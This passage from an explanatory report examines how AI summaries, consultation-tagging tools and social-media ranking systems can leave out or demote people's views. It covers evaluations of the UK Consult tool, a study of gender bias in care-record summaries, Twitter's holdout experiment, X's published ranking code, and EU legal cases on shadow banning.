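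But "dissent" is too broad a description of what was left out. One sceptical group in the education topic was almost fully covered. The totals imply the same for a group of 415 responses called "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness", because the other groups account for all but about ten of the 422 excluded responses on trust. The official summary of that topic has a sentence about strong scepticism and demands for strict regulation. Yet half the responses in a group that wanted transparency and regulation, which is not a radical position, were excluded.

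The omissions seem to be more specific. The trust summary poorly represented people who doubted that anyone could hold technology companies to account, and the education summary poorly represented people who objected to how schools adopt technology. Mahajan had a model compare the education summary with the views of these critics and of people who wanted workforce skills, and it found only the workforce side represented. These descriptions of the groups are provisional, because a language model named each group based on ten of its responses. An official could read all 193 responses in the most distrustful group in a day or so and find out what they had in common.

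Mahajan accepts that low coverage is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove exclusion. If someone wrote that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", the coverage score may be modest even though the summary includes a milder version of the point. The audit also cannot show that AI caused the omissions, because officials drafted the report using the models' output, and either the officials or the models could have dropped a point. To find out which, an auditor would need the department's internal classifications and drafts.

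Coverage is also less reliable for individuals than for groups. Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, which classified 86 to 91 per cent of responses in the same way as the original. Much of this agreement comes from the majority of responses that count as included whichever model is used. If each model excludes about 16 per cent of responses, a second model would include between roughly a quarter and almost half of the people whom the original excluded. Mahajan's free auditing tool, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, has a page where people can check whether a summary represented them, but some would get a different answer with a different embedding model.

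### Sorting responses into themes

The British government uses AI for the narrower task of sorting responses, and officials do the writing. Its Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers, built a tool called Consult that reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes. Officials edit and approve the list, and Consult then tags each answer with the themes it contains. A dashboard shows how common each theme is and lets officials open the original answers.

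The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a real consultation, with more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. A UK government press release of May 2025, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, gave Consult's F1 score as 0.76. The full evaluation, *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (Makinson and colleagues, 2025), found that Consult ranked the themes almost exactly as expert reviewers did. *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (Horton, 2025) reports that Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts spent another 22 hours checking the results.

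F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer tags the tenant's email with "damp", "child's health" and "unanswered letters", and Consult tags it with only the first two. Both of Consult's tags are right, so its precision is 1. It found two of the three themes, so its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.8.

The largest test, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), involved 125 reviewers and 87,738 answers to a consultation about health and disability benefits. Consult's average F1 was 0.816 against a single reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator concluded that Consult agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with one another. Reviewers left Consult's tags unchanged for 73 per cent of answers.

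That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because reviewers saw Consult's tags already ticked and could change them. A reviewer's tags therefore differ from Consult's only by that reviewer's edits, but can differ from another reviewer's by both reviewers' edits. If each reviewer independently changed 27 per cent of answers, each would agree with Consult on 73 per cent, but both would leave Consult's tags alone on only 53 per cent. Reviewers would then usually agree more with Consult than with each other, even if Consult were no better than they were.

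People also tend to accept a suggestion that is already in front of them. The median reviewer spent 19 seconds on an answer. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested a similar tool, built with the Alan Turing Institute. The tool's F1 was 0.75 when researchers tagged the answers without seeing the AI's tags, and 0.93 when they corrected the AI's tags. The two tests used different questions, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap, but 0.75 is the safer estimate of how closely the tool and an independent person agree.

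In the benefits evaluation, Consult also tagged a separate batch of answers that people had sent through a campaign website, some of them about what losing a disability benefit would do to their lives. In the first round of checking, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two sets of reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the next round, with one reviewer per answer, it scored 0.86. The Incubator calls the findings encouraging but doesn't explain the jump. Without an explanation, neither round's scores are a reliable measure of how well Consult tagged these answers.

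### What an F1 score leaves out

Consult can only tag themes that are on its list, and an F1 score for tagging doesn't count a theme's absence from the list as an error. Reviewers from the Incubator for AI could choose "None of the above" when an answer made a substantive point that the list didn't cover. They did so for 4.5 per cent of answers, or roughly 3,200 in the main round of checking. The evaluation treats this as a sign that the list was complete enough.

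When the Department for Transport tested its tool without human help, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes (75 per cent) that people had found in the same answers. About half of the themes it proposed matched none of the human ones, although some of these may have been real points that people had missed. In live use, officials reviewed and corrected the tool's list of themes, which was the most important human check in the process.

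The manual method misses themes too. The department's guidance suggests that analysts draw up their list of themes after reading 100 to 200 responses. If one person in a hundred makes a particular point, a random sample of 100 responses has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. The department's tool processes every response and searches separately for rare but relevant points, labelled "golden insights". Used well, it could find points that the manual method would miss.

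Rare points can still disappear later. To check whether Consult's mistakes would change the overall picture, the Incubator compared how the themes ranked before and after reviewers' corrections. Themes moved by half a place on average, but the comparison left out any theme found in fewer than 5 per cent of the answers to a question. If 5,000 people answered, a point that 240 of them made could have lost half its tags without affecting the comparison. Reviewers added 19,047 tags and removed 6,498, so most of their corrections were for things they thought Consult had missed.

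A correct tag may also preserve very little of what someone wrote. The tenant's email could get the right tags and a perfect F1, and then appear in the final report as one of 412 responses under "damp". The F1 score doesn't test whether officials later mention the cough, quote the email or even open it. Mahajan's coverage score has faults, but unlike the British scores, it compares people's words with the text that ministers read. DSIT, the science and technology department, stresses in *Consult*, its transparency record for the tool, that the tool makes no policy decisions, but the officials who make them may rely on its counts.

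The limited British evidence on fairness between groups is reassuring. Consult's F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not, and "None of the above" was equally common in both groups. The Department for Transport found no consistent difference by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or first language. The department's test covered three questions and people recruited through a research website, only seven of whom had no formal qualifications and eleven of whom were over 70. It also covered only the tagging, so it would not show whether the tool is more likely to overlook a theme raised mainly by older people.

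Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports on 18 sessions that the research foundation ran with the Incubator in May and June 2025. In these sessions, 144 members of the public learned about Consult and discussed it. Afterwards, 60 per cent felt positive about government using the tool and 18 per cent felt negative, but only 42 per cent were comfortable with the level of risk. Many doubted that AI would understand slang, sarcasm or strong emotion.

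When participants could choose up to three safeguards, 85 per cent included human oversight. They wanted officials to check more responses when the subject was sensitive or local. In a press release that same May, the government said Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reading every response. This fits what participants wanted if officials check a large enough sample, but nobody asked them how large it should be. Participants also approved the tool on the basis that it sorts answers into themes approved by officials. Nesta says a version that removed the officials' approval, or began interpreting the results, would need a new assessment.

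### Care records with the gender changed

A summary can also leave out part of one person's story. Councils in England keep long records on older people who need care, and social workers may decide what help someone gets after reading a summary of those records. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, tested whether the summary depends on the person's gender.

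Rickman took a London council's real descriptions of 617 older people and had Llama 3, a model from Meta, make a copy of each with the gender changed. "Mrs Smith", who cannot move around her flat without help, became "Mr Smith" with the same difficulty. Rickman used software to check that both versions had the same number of sentences and words, and left out texts that would mean something different for the other gender, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. Llama 3, Google's Gemma and two older models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

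Gemma's summaries of the male versions contained more about physical and mental health and described needs more directly than its summaries of the female versions, which played down needs more often. Llama 3 showed no significant difference in tone, topics or choice of words. Both models date from 2024, and councils now have much newer ones to choose from, so the results are mainly useful for showing that models can differ in this way even when they seem equally suitable for the same job. A council would not find such a difference by reading one summary at a time.

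Since the facts in each pair were the same, Rickman could attribute the difference to the gender in the text, which neither the parliamentary study nor the Canadian audit could do for party or opinion. The evidence on topics comes from word counts, but these include the same person's record at several lengths, the same problem as in the pooled TikTok readings. A test with this problem tends to exaggerate differences, so its finding of no difference for Llama 3 is more convincing.

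Rickman did not test whether social workers would offer a woman less care after reading Gemma's summary. This is plausible, because councils allocate care according to need and a reader can't respond to a need the summary leaves out. A housing office could run the same test on its morning digest and count how often it still mentions the mould, the cough and the earlier letters.

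## Experiments, code and logs from inside platforms

The operator of a ranking system can test it by giving some readers, picked at random, an unranked list and comparing what they see with what everyone else sees. The people and their messages stay the same and the ranking changes, unlike in Rickman's test of care records, which changed the person and kept the model the same.

Outsiders can't separate the effects of a ranking system from those of its audience in this way. For example, tweets with links got fewer views on X, but outsiders can't tell whether X held them back or the people who posted them had less active followers. When readers are randomly assigned to get the ranking or not, both groups contain about the same share of active followers, and senders write the same posts for both. If the difference in reach is too large to be chance, it must come from the ranking.

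The housing office could list emails in order of arrival on a randomly chosen half of mornings and let the assistant rank them on the rest. If officers opened 40 per cent of damp complaints on the order-of-arrival mornings and 15 per cent on the others, the assistant's ranking would have caused the gap. The experiment would not show why the assistant ranked damp complaints low. It may have learned to do so because officers used to skip them.

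### Twitter's unranked control group

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it left out a random 1 per cent of users, who still saw tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. Twitter kept this group, called a holdout, to monitor and improve the ranking. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) used it to measure the reach of politicians. They compared the holdout, which by then included nearly 2 million accounts active every day, with a random group four times as large that had the ranked timeline.

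They counted a user as reached if at least half of a tweet stayed on the screen for half a second. For each day, the amplification ratio is

a = (T + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1

where T is the number of people in the ranked group who saw at least one of the sender's tweets, and C is the same number in the holdout. The 4 corrects for the sizes of the groups, and the added numbers prevent division by zero. If a politician reached 6,000 people in the ranked group and 1,000 in the holdout, the ratio is about 50 per cent, so a user with ranking was half as likely again to see that politician. A negative ratio means that ranking reduced the politician's reach.

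The study covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party, and in six countries it increased the main right-wing party's reach more than the main left-wing party's. The gap was widest in Canada, where the increase was 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. There was no significant difference in Germany. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

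Individual politicians varied much more. Some had ratios of up to 400 per cent, while others reached fewer people with ranking than without it. In the United States, Britain and Canada, Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between a politician's own ratio and their party.

The party result and the individual result can both be right, because the ratio counts people, not views, so a party's figure depends partly on how far its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and without ranking each politician reaches 100 people whom none of the others reach. Ranking doubles the reach of all four, so each has a ratio of 100 per cent. If one party's politicians now reach the same 200 people, that party still reaches 200 and has a ratio of 0. If the other party's politicians reach separate audiences, their party reaches 400 and has a ratio of 100 per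 cent.

The experiment doesn't explain why the ranking favoured right-wing parties. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics suggested one possible cause in *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* If left-wing users reply to conservative politicians to ridicule them, a system that promotes posts with many replies may show those politicians' posts to more people. The ranking would still have caused the extra reach, but in response to users' behaviour.

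### What the amplification ratio misses

Ranking also affected the holdout group indirectly, because its members saw tweets that people with ranked timelines had found and retweeted. Huszár and colleagues therefore think their figures probably understate the effect of ranking.

The ratio also can't detect a restriction that applies to both groups, as Twitter's rules on spam and other restricted content did. If Twitter hid a politician's tweets from nine in ten users, reach might fall from 4,000 to 400 in the ranked group and from 1,000 to 100 in the holdout, and the ratio would stay close to 0. The shadowbans that Le Merrer's team found could therefore be missing from these results.

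For an ordinary user, the ratio is close to useless. Someone whose tweets reached 200 daily users would have reached about eight people in the ranked group and two in the holdout. Ranking made no difference to this person's reach, but the formula gives 9/12 − 1, or −25 per cent, because the numbers it adds have a large effect when audiences are tiny. With one more reader in the holdout, it would give −44 per cent. An operator would have to combine data from many such users to learn anything.

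A ratio of 0 doesn't mean that a sender's reach was fair, either, since a chronological timeline favours people who post often. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) counted how many tweets by each author appeared in users' ranked and chronological Twitter timelines. News outlets were far more dominant in the chronological timelines, which are also more open to spam. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) adapted the ratio so that outsiders could use it, comparing the timelines of left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts with those of balanced ones. This comparison shows how the feed differs between readers, but not how it would look without ranking.

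### Experiments that change people's feeds

Most feed experiments measure how ranking affects readers. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the sites, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment run without X's help. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so in the summer of 2023 the researchers randomly assigned American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 of them. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one became more conservative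 on current issues. For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on attitudes.

Gauthier and his co-authors also measured how ranking affected senders. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both their chronological and ranked feeds. News outlets accounted for 26.7 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3 per cent in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. Each reader supplied both feeds, so differences between audiences can't explain these gaps. The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the ranked one. An unknown writer may therefore have little chance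 in the ranked feed, although some of the posts there had probably been up for longer and had more time to collect likes.

The asymmetry in attitudes may have arisen because people who moved to the ranked feed began following conservative activists and kept following them. Activists who gained followers through ranking could then reach those followers in the chronological feed too. A holdout created today would have the same problem, because ranking has already influenced whom its members follow. Members of Twitter's holdout had never had a ranked home timeline, but they did get other recommendations, such as whom to follow.

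Researchers can also reorder a feed on the reader's own computer. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a browser extension by Piccardi and colleagues that intercepts posts and reranks them before they appear, without the platform's cooperation. According to Gauthier and colleagues, Piccardi's team changed how hostile readers felt towards the other party by moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down on X. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extended the method to Facebook and Reddit with an extension that could add posts as well as move them, and tested five altered feeds against a control group. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension in 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week.

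Both extension studies measured effects on readers. They can hardly measure a sender's total reach, because changing what a few thousand people see barely affects the audience of someone with a million followers, and few participants would ever see a post by someone with fifty followers.

Bluesky offers a way round this because outsiders can build feeds that its users can choose. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, recommend such platforms to researchers who want to change a live recommendation system. A researcher who runs a feed could randomise its ranking and record every post it sends out, to measure both senders' exposure and the effects on readers. The results would apply only to people who chose that feed.

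### Labels in the Twitter Files

Internal records can reveal a demotion that an experiment would miss. In December 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, he let a few journalists see company documents, which they published as the "Twitter Files". One of them, Bari Weiss, posted screenshots of the tool that staff used to manage accounts. They showed a "Trends Blacklist" tag on the account of Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed Covid lockdowns, and a "Do Not Amplify" tag on that of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Staff called the practice "visibility filtering".

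The screenshots are strong evidence that Twitter had put these settings on these accounts. They don't show how many readers the accounts lost because of the tags. They also can't show political bias, because nobody published a full list of tagged accounts from which to check how often left-wing users had the same tags. The DoNotAmplify label also appears in ranking code that X later published. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) identifies the rules that apply the label's effects, but not what causes an account or post to receive it.

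### X's published ranking code

Bekavac and Mayer audited the version of the code that X released in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. At 13 points, they could trace no further because X had withheld something, such as a model, a list or a setting.

Among other things, the released code lacked definitions for the labels that Grok, a language model made by Musk's company xAI, could give a post. These included spam, low quality and "slop", and some could lead to the post's removal from the feed. Grok could also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this is only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the released ranking code that used it. If X switched on a logging option, it could record how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts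 it had shown each user.

They also checked whether the current system could reach each piece of code. X had left behind parts of its 2023 system, including references to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. The 2025 feed could not reach those filters, but someone who only searched the files could have reported that X was suppressing links to its competitors.

In January 2026, X published a rewritten system built around a transformer (the type of neural network used in language models) adapted from an early version of Grok. According to Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, this release lacked the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training), and nobody could run it. In May, X added a small trained model that outsiders could run.

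Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that the release of 13 August went further and included the coefficients X uses to score posts. The transformer predicts how likely a particular reader is to like a post, reply to it, report it or take other actions. X multiplies each probability by its coefficient and adds up the results. This table uses X's coefficients with invented probabilities.

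| Predicted action | Coefficient | Probability | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.0300 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.0200 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.0100 |
| Tap "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.0216 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.0047 |
| Total | | | 0.0337 |

If the model raised its estimate of the probability that a reader would tap "Not interested" from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent, the score would fall by 64 per cent, even if no reader had tapped the button. After the release, some people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X replied that the coefficients apply to predicted probabilities, and that a like is on average more than a thousand times as likely as a report.

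Other published rules adjust the score. A post from someone the reader doesn't follow keeps only 75 per cent of its score, and repeated posts by one author lose more. A boost can lift new posts by authors with up to 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. X's visibility filters can also hide a labelled post from people who don't follow its author, while followers still see it. The author could keep getting likes from regular readers without knowing that the post no longer reaches new ones.

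X also began testing a tool called Under the Hood, which gives some users statistics on the labels that may have limited their visibility in the past month. Punto Informatico's *X spiega come funziona la visibilità dei post* found no labels for political content in the tool's list. Antipov, however, describes a "civic integrity" label in the filtering code that can confine a post to its author's own page. Because the tool only covers labels, users whose posts have no label but score badly wouldn't learn from it why they lost readers.

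### What code can't show without the trained model

An auditor can check a written ranking rule by reading the code. In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a blue checkmark, which people can buy, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that these boosts no longer ran in the 2025 version. Instead, the ranking model received the author's checkmark status as one of its inputs. The model might give the checkmark a lot of weight or ignore it, and only someone with the trained model could find out which.

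The 2026 system relies even more on learning. X (2026) said in its documentation for the May release that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most other hand-written rules. If the model has learned to predict fewer likes for posts in a particular dialect, the dialect won't appear anywhere in the code. Publishing the coefficients wouldn't expose the disadvantage, because it would be in the predicted probabilities. An auditor could run paired tests on the small model, but the full-sized one might behave differently. The August release included synthetic data for experiments, but auditors can't use it to find out what the live system has learned from real users.

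Language-model labels are also hard to audit because Grok may label the same post differently if an auditor runs it again. Bekavac and Mayer point out that X stores each label and reuses it. To find out why a post disappeared, an auditor would need that stored label as well as Grok's instructions.

Published code also goes out of date. Mick, a user who follows the releases, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December the coefficient for "Not interested" had moved from −43.2 to −55.72. He calls this a heavier penalty, but by his figures the coefficient for a like had also risen, to 0.708, so one "Not interested" offset about 79 likes, compared with 86 in August. He also found a new rule that removes the credit for predicted replies from posts that solicit them, but the public code did not include the switch that would show whether the rule was on.

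### Who controls the evidence

Twitter had its holdout for about five years before Huszár and colleagues published their results. Most of them worked at Twitter, and they say they chose the question themselves after also considering abuse and misinformation. Twitter's policy, legal, investor relations and communications teams had to approve the paper. None asked for changes, and the result was unflattering, so the review doesn't seem to have distorted the paper. But the company could have blocked publication, and readers can't tell what other experiments on the holdout found.

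Condom-Tibau and colleagues say that partnerships between platforms and academics are rare and highly selective, and that platforms usually keep their own experiments secret. More people can examine published code, but X still decides what to release and when. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code and to let outside reviewers check that it matched the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Without such a check, outsiders have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

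LinkedIn could use a holdout to investigate the complaint that its feed shows women's posts to fewer people. It would give a random group of members a chronological feed and compare the amplification ratios of men and women. The comparison would show whether ranking helped men more, even if the system used job titles or phrasing instead of gender. Members can't run this test because only LinkedIn can assign their feeds and count who saw each post.

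## What the law makes operators record and disclose

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the most ambitious legal attempt to make a company tell people some of what it does with their posts. It sets rules for companies that store, spread or search other people's content. Only one of the duties in this table requires a company to write to the sender.

| Article | What the company must do | Who finds out | What a low-ranked sender learns |
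|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Set out in its terms how it restricts content | Anyone who reads the terms | The rules, but not whether the platform applied them to her |
| 17 | Send a statement of reasons when it restricts content or an account | The affected user | Nothing, unless the platform restricted her |
| 27 | Describe the main parameters of its recommender system and why they matter | Anyone who reads the terms | Which factors count in general |
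| 34 and 37 | Assess the risks its service poses to society, and pay for an independent audit, every year | Regulators and auditors, then the public in edited reports | Nothing about her own posts |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Those regulators and researchers | Nothing, unless a published study happens to cover her |

Articles 34, 37 and 40 apply only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

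A statement of reasons must name the restriction and, where relevant, its duration. It must also give the facts behind the restriction, the law or term the content broke, any use of automation, and the ways to contest it. In *An end to shadow banning?*, Leerssen (2023) argues that this requirement amounts to a ban on shadow banning. The Act's preamble uses "shadow banning" in its old sense of secretly blocking a user, but it also lists "demotion in ranking or in recommender systems" among the restrictions that require a statement.

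### A restriction and a low rank

Article 17 applies when a platform restricts content that it considers illegal or contrary to its terms. Deleting a post is clearly a restriction, but a ranking always puts some posts below others, so critics of the rule ask what a demoted post should be compared with and how much visibility anyone was entitled to.

Leerssen proposes that the law distinguish demotion from ordinary ranking by looking at how the software is built. Facebook says its feed gathers several hundred candidate posts, scores them by predicted engagement, and then runs "integrity processes" that lower the scores of posts such as suspected spam. Under his proposal, the scoring would count as ordinary ranking, and a reduction made after it would count as a demotion.

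Suppose that three posts all end up with a score of 0.30:

- Ana's post scored 0.60, and a hate speech filter then halved it.
- Ben's post scored 0.30 because the model expected few people to like it.
- Carla's post would have scored 0.60 last month, but the platform has since given less weight to comments, which her posts attract.

All three lose the same exposure, but on Leerssen's reading the platform owes only Ana a statement of reasons. Ben and Carla can read the platform's general description of its ranking under Article 27. If the platform keeps that description up to date, Carla might guess what happened.

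Facebook made a change like the one that affected Carla when it cut the weight of "Angry" reactions to zero. It had counted them as a stronger signal than a "Like", but found that they were associated with disinformation and low-quality posts. Posts that made people angry lost reach, yet Facebook hadn't demoted any particular post. Leerssen accepts that his definition misses this kind of power. He also warns that Article 17 might encourage platforms to move their most controversial measures to parts of the system that the law doesn't count as moderation. This could happen without any intention to evade the law. X now leaves most of its ranking to a trained model, and if a penalty that used to be applied separately becomes part of such a model's scoring, there is no later reduction to report.

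Even Ana can't find out how many readers she lost. The platform knows it halved her score, but it can only estimate how many people would have read the post otherwise, because early readers bring in later ones.

### How X hid Danny Mekić

Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, had more than 20,000 followers on X and paid $9.68 a month for a Premium account. On 11 October 2023 he posted a link to a news report about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for images of child abuse. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X's detection software restricted his account. X stopped suggesting his name to people who tried to mention him, left his posts out of search results, and kept them out of the timelines of people who didn't follow him.

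X didn't tell him about the restriction. He learned of it two days later from users who couldn't find his account, and he wrote to the company. An automatic reply said that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". On 16 October X reviewed the restriction, decided it had been a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him. X's lawyers did not identify the post that had caused the restriction until 12 January 2024, after he had gone to court.

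Mekić brought two cases and represented himself in both. In the first, under the European small claims procedure, he relied on his contract and on the DSA. X argued that Article 17 covers only restrictions on "specific" information, and that it had restricted a whole account. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) rejected this on 5 July, because reducing the visibility of an account also reduces the visibility of every post in it. X also said that it couldn't be expected to send Article 17 notices, given the number of messages on its service. The judge answered that large platforms have more obligations under the DSA.

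The judge found that X had breached Article 17 but refused to formally declare the breach, since Mekić by then knew the reasons and hadn't claimed any harm from it. The judge did declare a breach of contract, and held that X couldn't rely on terms that let it withdraw paid features at any time for any reason. X had to give Mekić a proper point of contact within two weeks or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000. It also had to refund $1.87, which matches six days of October at his monthly rate.

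*The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) calls this ruling the first to award damages under the DSA. But the judge awarded them for breach of contract, so the ruling is little help to people who use X without paying.

### The second case and its appeal

Mekić's other case relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right to see the data an organisation holds about them, and extra rights when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. X argued that people had set the software's parameters, so the decision wasn't automated. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled on 4 July that the test was whether a person had taken part in the decision to restrict this account, and found that nobody had.

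The court also found that the restriction affected Mekić significantly. He used the account for his professional profile, and an association with child abuse could have had serious consequences, including a report to the American authorities. X should therefore have told him about the restriction when it imposed it, without being asked. This matters for people whom the DSA leaves out, because the GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, not just platforms.

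The court gave X a month to hand over Mekić's data or pay €4,000 a day. The order covered any reputation scores and labels attached to his account, as well as his entries in Guano, an internal system that keeps a chronological list of every action taken on an account. X had denied using reputation scores and labels, but the court found Mekić's screenshots more convincing. The court dismissed his request for information about a "blacklist" because he had no evidence that he was on one.

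X appealed, and released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out to protect its trade secrets. According to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data or face daily* (2026), Mekić had received only about 10 per cent of his data. Irion, Leerssen and Metikos, in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion for the appeal, saw limited risk that people would use such information to get round moderation. (Leerssen is therefore a participant in the dispute as well as a commentator on it.)

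The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026, after reading the full notes and considering X's objections section by section, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X couldn't explain how showing Mekić his own content labels would help anyone evade its systems, and some of the spam labels were out of date. The court let X withhold employees' names. It also let X give Mekić only the day of each automated action, because the exact times could show bot operators how quickly X's defences respond.

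The dispute over the records of this roughly five-day restriction took two and a half years. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the ruling took effect immediately, but that it applied existing law to one set of facts and didn't change what the right of access means.

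A court in Ghent had earlier awarded far more on similar grounds. Meta had to pay Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, €27,279 for undisclosed restrictions on his visibility. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, Meta had failed to tell him that it was making automated decisions, how they worked or how they could affect him.

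Mekić was also fortunate that a missing account is easy to confirm. Leerssen points out that a user whose posts are only ranked lower in other people's feeds would struggle to prove it in court. X also kept Mekić out of strangers' timelines, but the judges knew this only because X admitted it.

### Enforcement so far

Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public EU database as well as to the user. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million of these statements from eight very large platforms. The database is useful for studying the restrictions that platforms report, but it has no entry if a platform never sends a statement, as with Mekić. Leerssen wrote in 2024 that there seemed to be a serious lack of compliance with Article 17 across the major platforms.

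Regulators have acted slowly on demotion. In proceedings against Facebook and Instagram that were already open in 2024, the Commission is examining, among other things, whether Meta properly notified users when it demoted political content. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned paid checkmarks, the site's advertising archive and researchers' access to public data.

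In March 2025, the Dutch regulator declined Mekić's request to act against X. Van Bruggen explained that the regulator chooses cases by harm, public interest and likely effect, and that an ongoing lawsuit can count against stepping in. DeGoedeZaak's *BURGERINITIATIEF*, a petition by Dutch campaign groups, says that the Netherlands hardly enforces the duty to tell users about hidden posts. The petition had more than 32,000 of the 40,000 signatures it needs to put the matter before parliament.

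Private groups have also gone to court over recommender systems. Article 27 requires a platform that offers several kinds of feed to make it easy to switch between them. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram users couldn't easily find a feed without profiling or keep it switched on. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court ordered Meta to make the user's choice permanent or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta's appeal led to a second judgment in March 2026. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, July 2026) still describes the case as an important early example of private enforcement that may influence how the rule is read across the EU. The rule protects readers, however, and an author benefits only if they pick a feed that happens to show her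 posts.

Researchers could in principle look for hidden demotion on everyone's behalf. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, approved researchers studying risks to society can request a very large platform's internal data through a national regulator, and others can request data that is already public. Albert finds in *What can the Digital Services Act do for you* that the tools so far are not enough to uncover the full evidence, particularly about algorithms that shape public opinion.

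### Inboxes and AI search

The DSA doesn't help the tenant. Article 17 applies to services that store content for the people who provide it, and the housing office only receives an email. Article 27 covers online platforms, and the Act's preamble says that email and private messaging services are not online platforms. Article 27 therefore doesn't require Google to describe how AI Inbox picks its topics.

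ChatGPT's search feature is closer to the kind of service the Act covers. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users for it in the EU, well above the 45 million at which the Commission can designate a search engine as very large. Designation brings yearly risk assessments, outside audits and data access for researchers, any of which could help explain a sudden fall in citations like Reddit's. But it probably wouldn't entitle the person who wrote the Reddit post to a statement of reasons, because Reddit, which stores her post, hasn't restricted it, and ChatGPT has only stopped linking to it.

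The GDPR offers the tenant more, at least if the office is in the EU. The score and the "not urgent" tag are probably personal data, because EU judges define the term broadly enough to include opinions and assessments about a person. The tenant can ask for them without giving a reason, and the office normally has a month to answer. But the tenant is unlikely to think of asking, because they don't know that the office uses an assistant.

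The right to be told without asking depends on whether software alone made a decision. The office would say that the assistant only sorted the mail and that the officer was free to scroll down. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A lawyer could argue by analogy that a ranking is an automated decision if officers never read past the first screen. This argument would extend the ruling considerably, from loans to inboxes, and the office's own reading logs might be the best evidence for it.

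### Rules for hiring and public services

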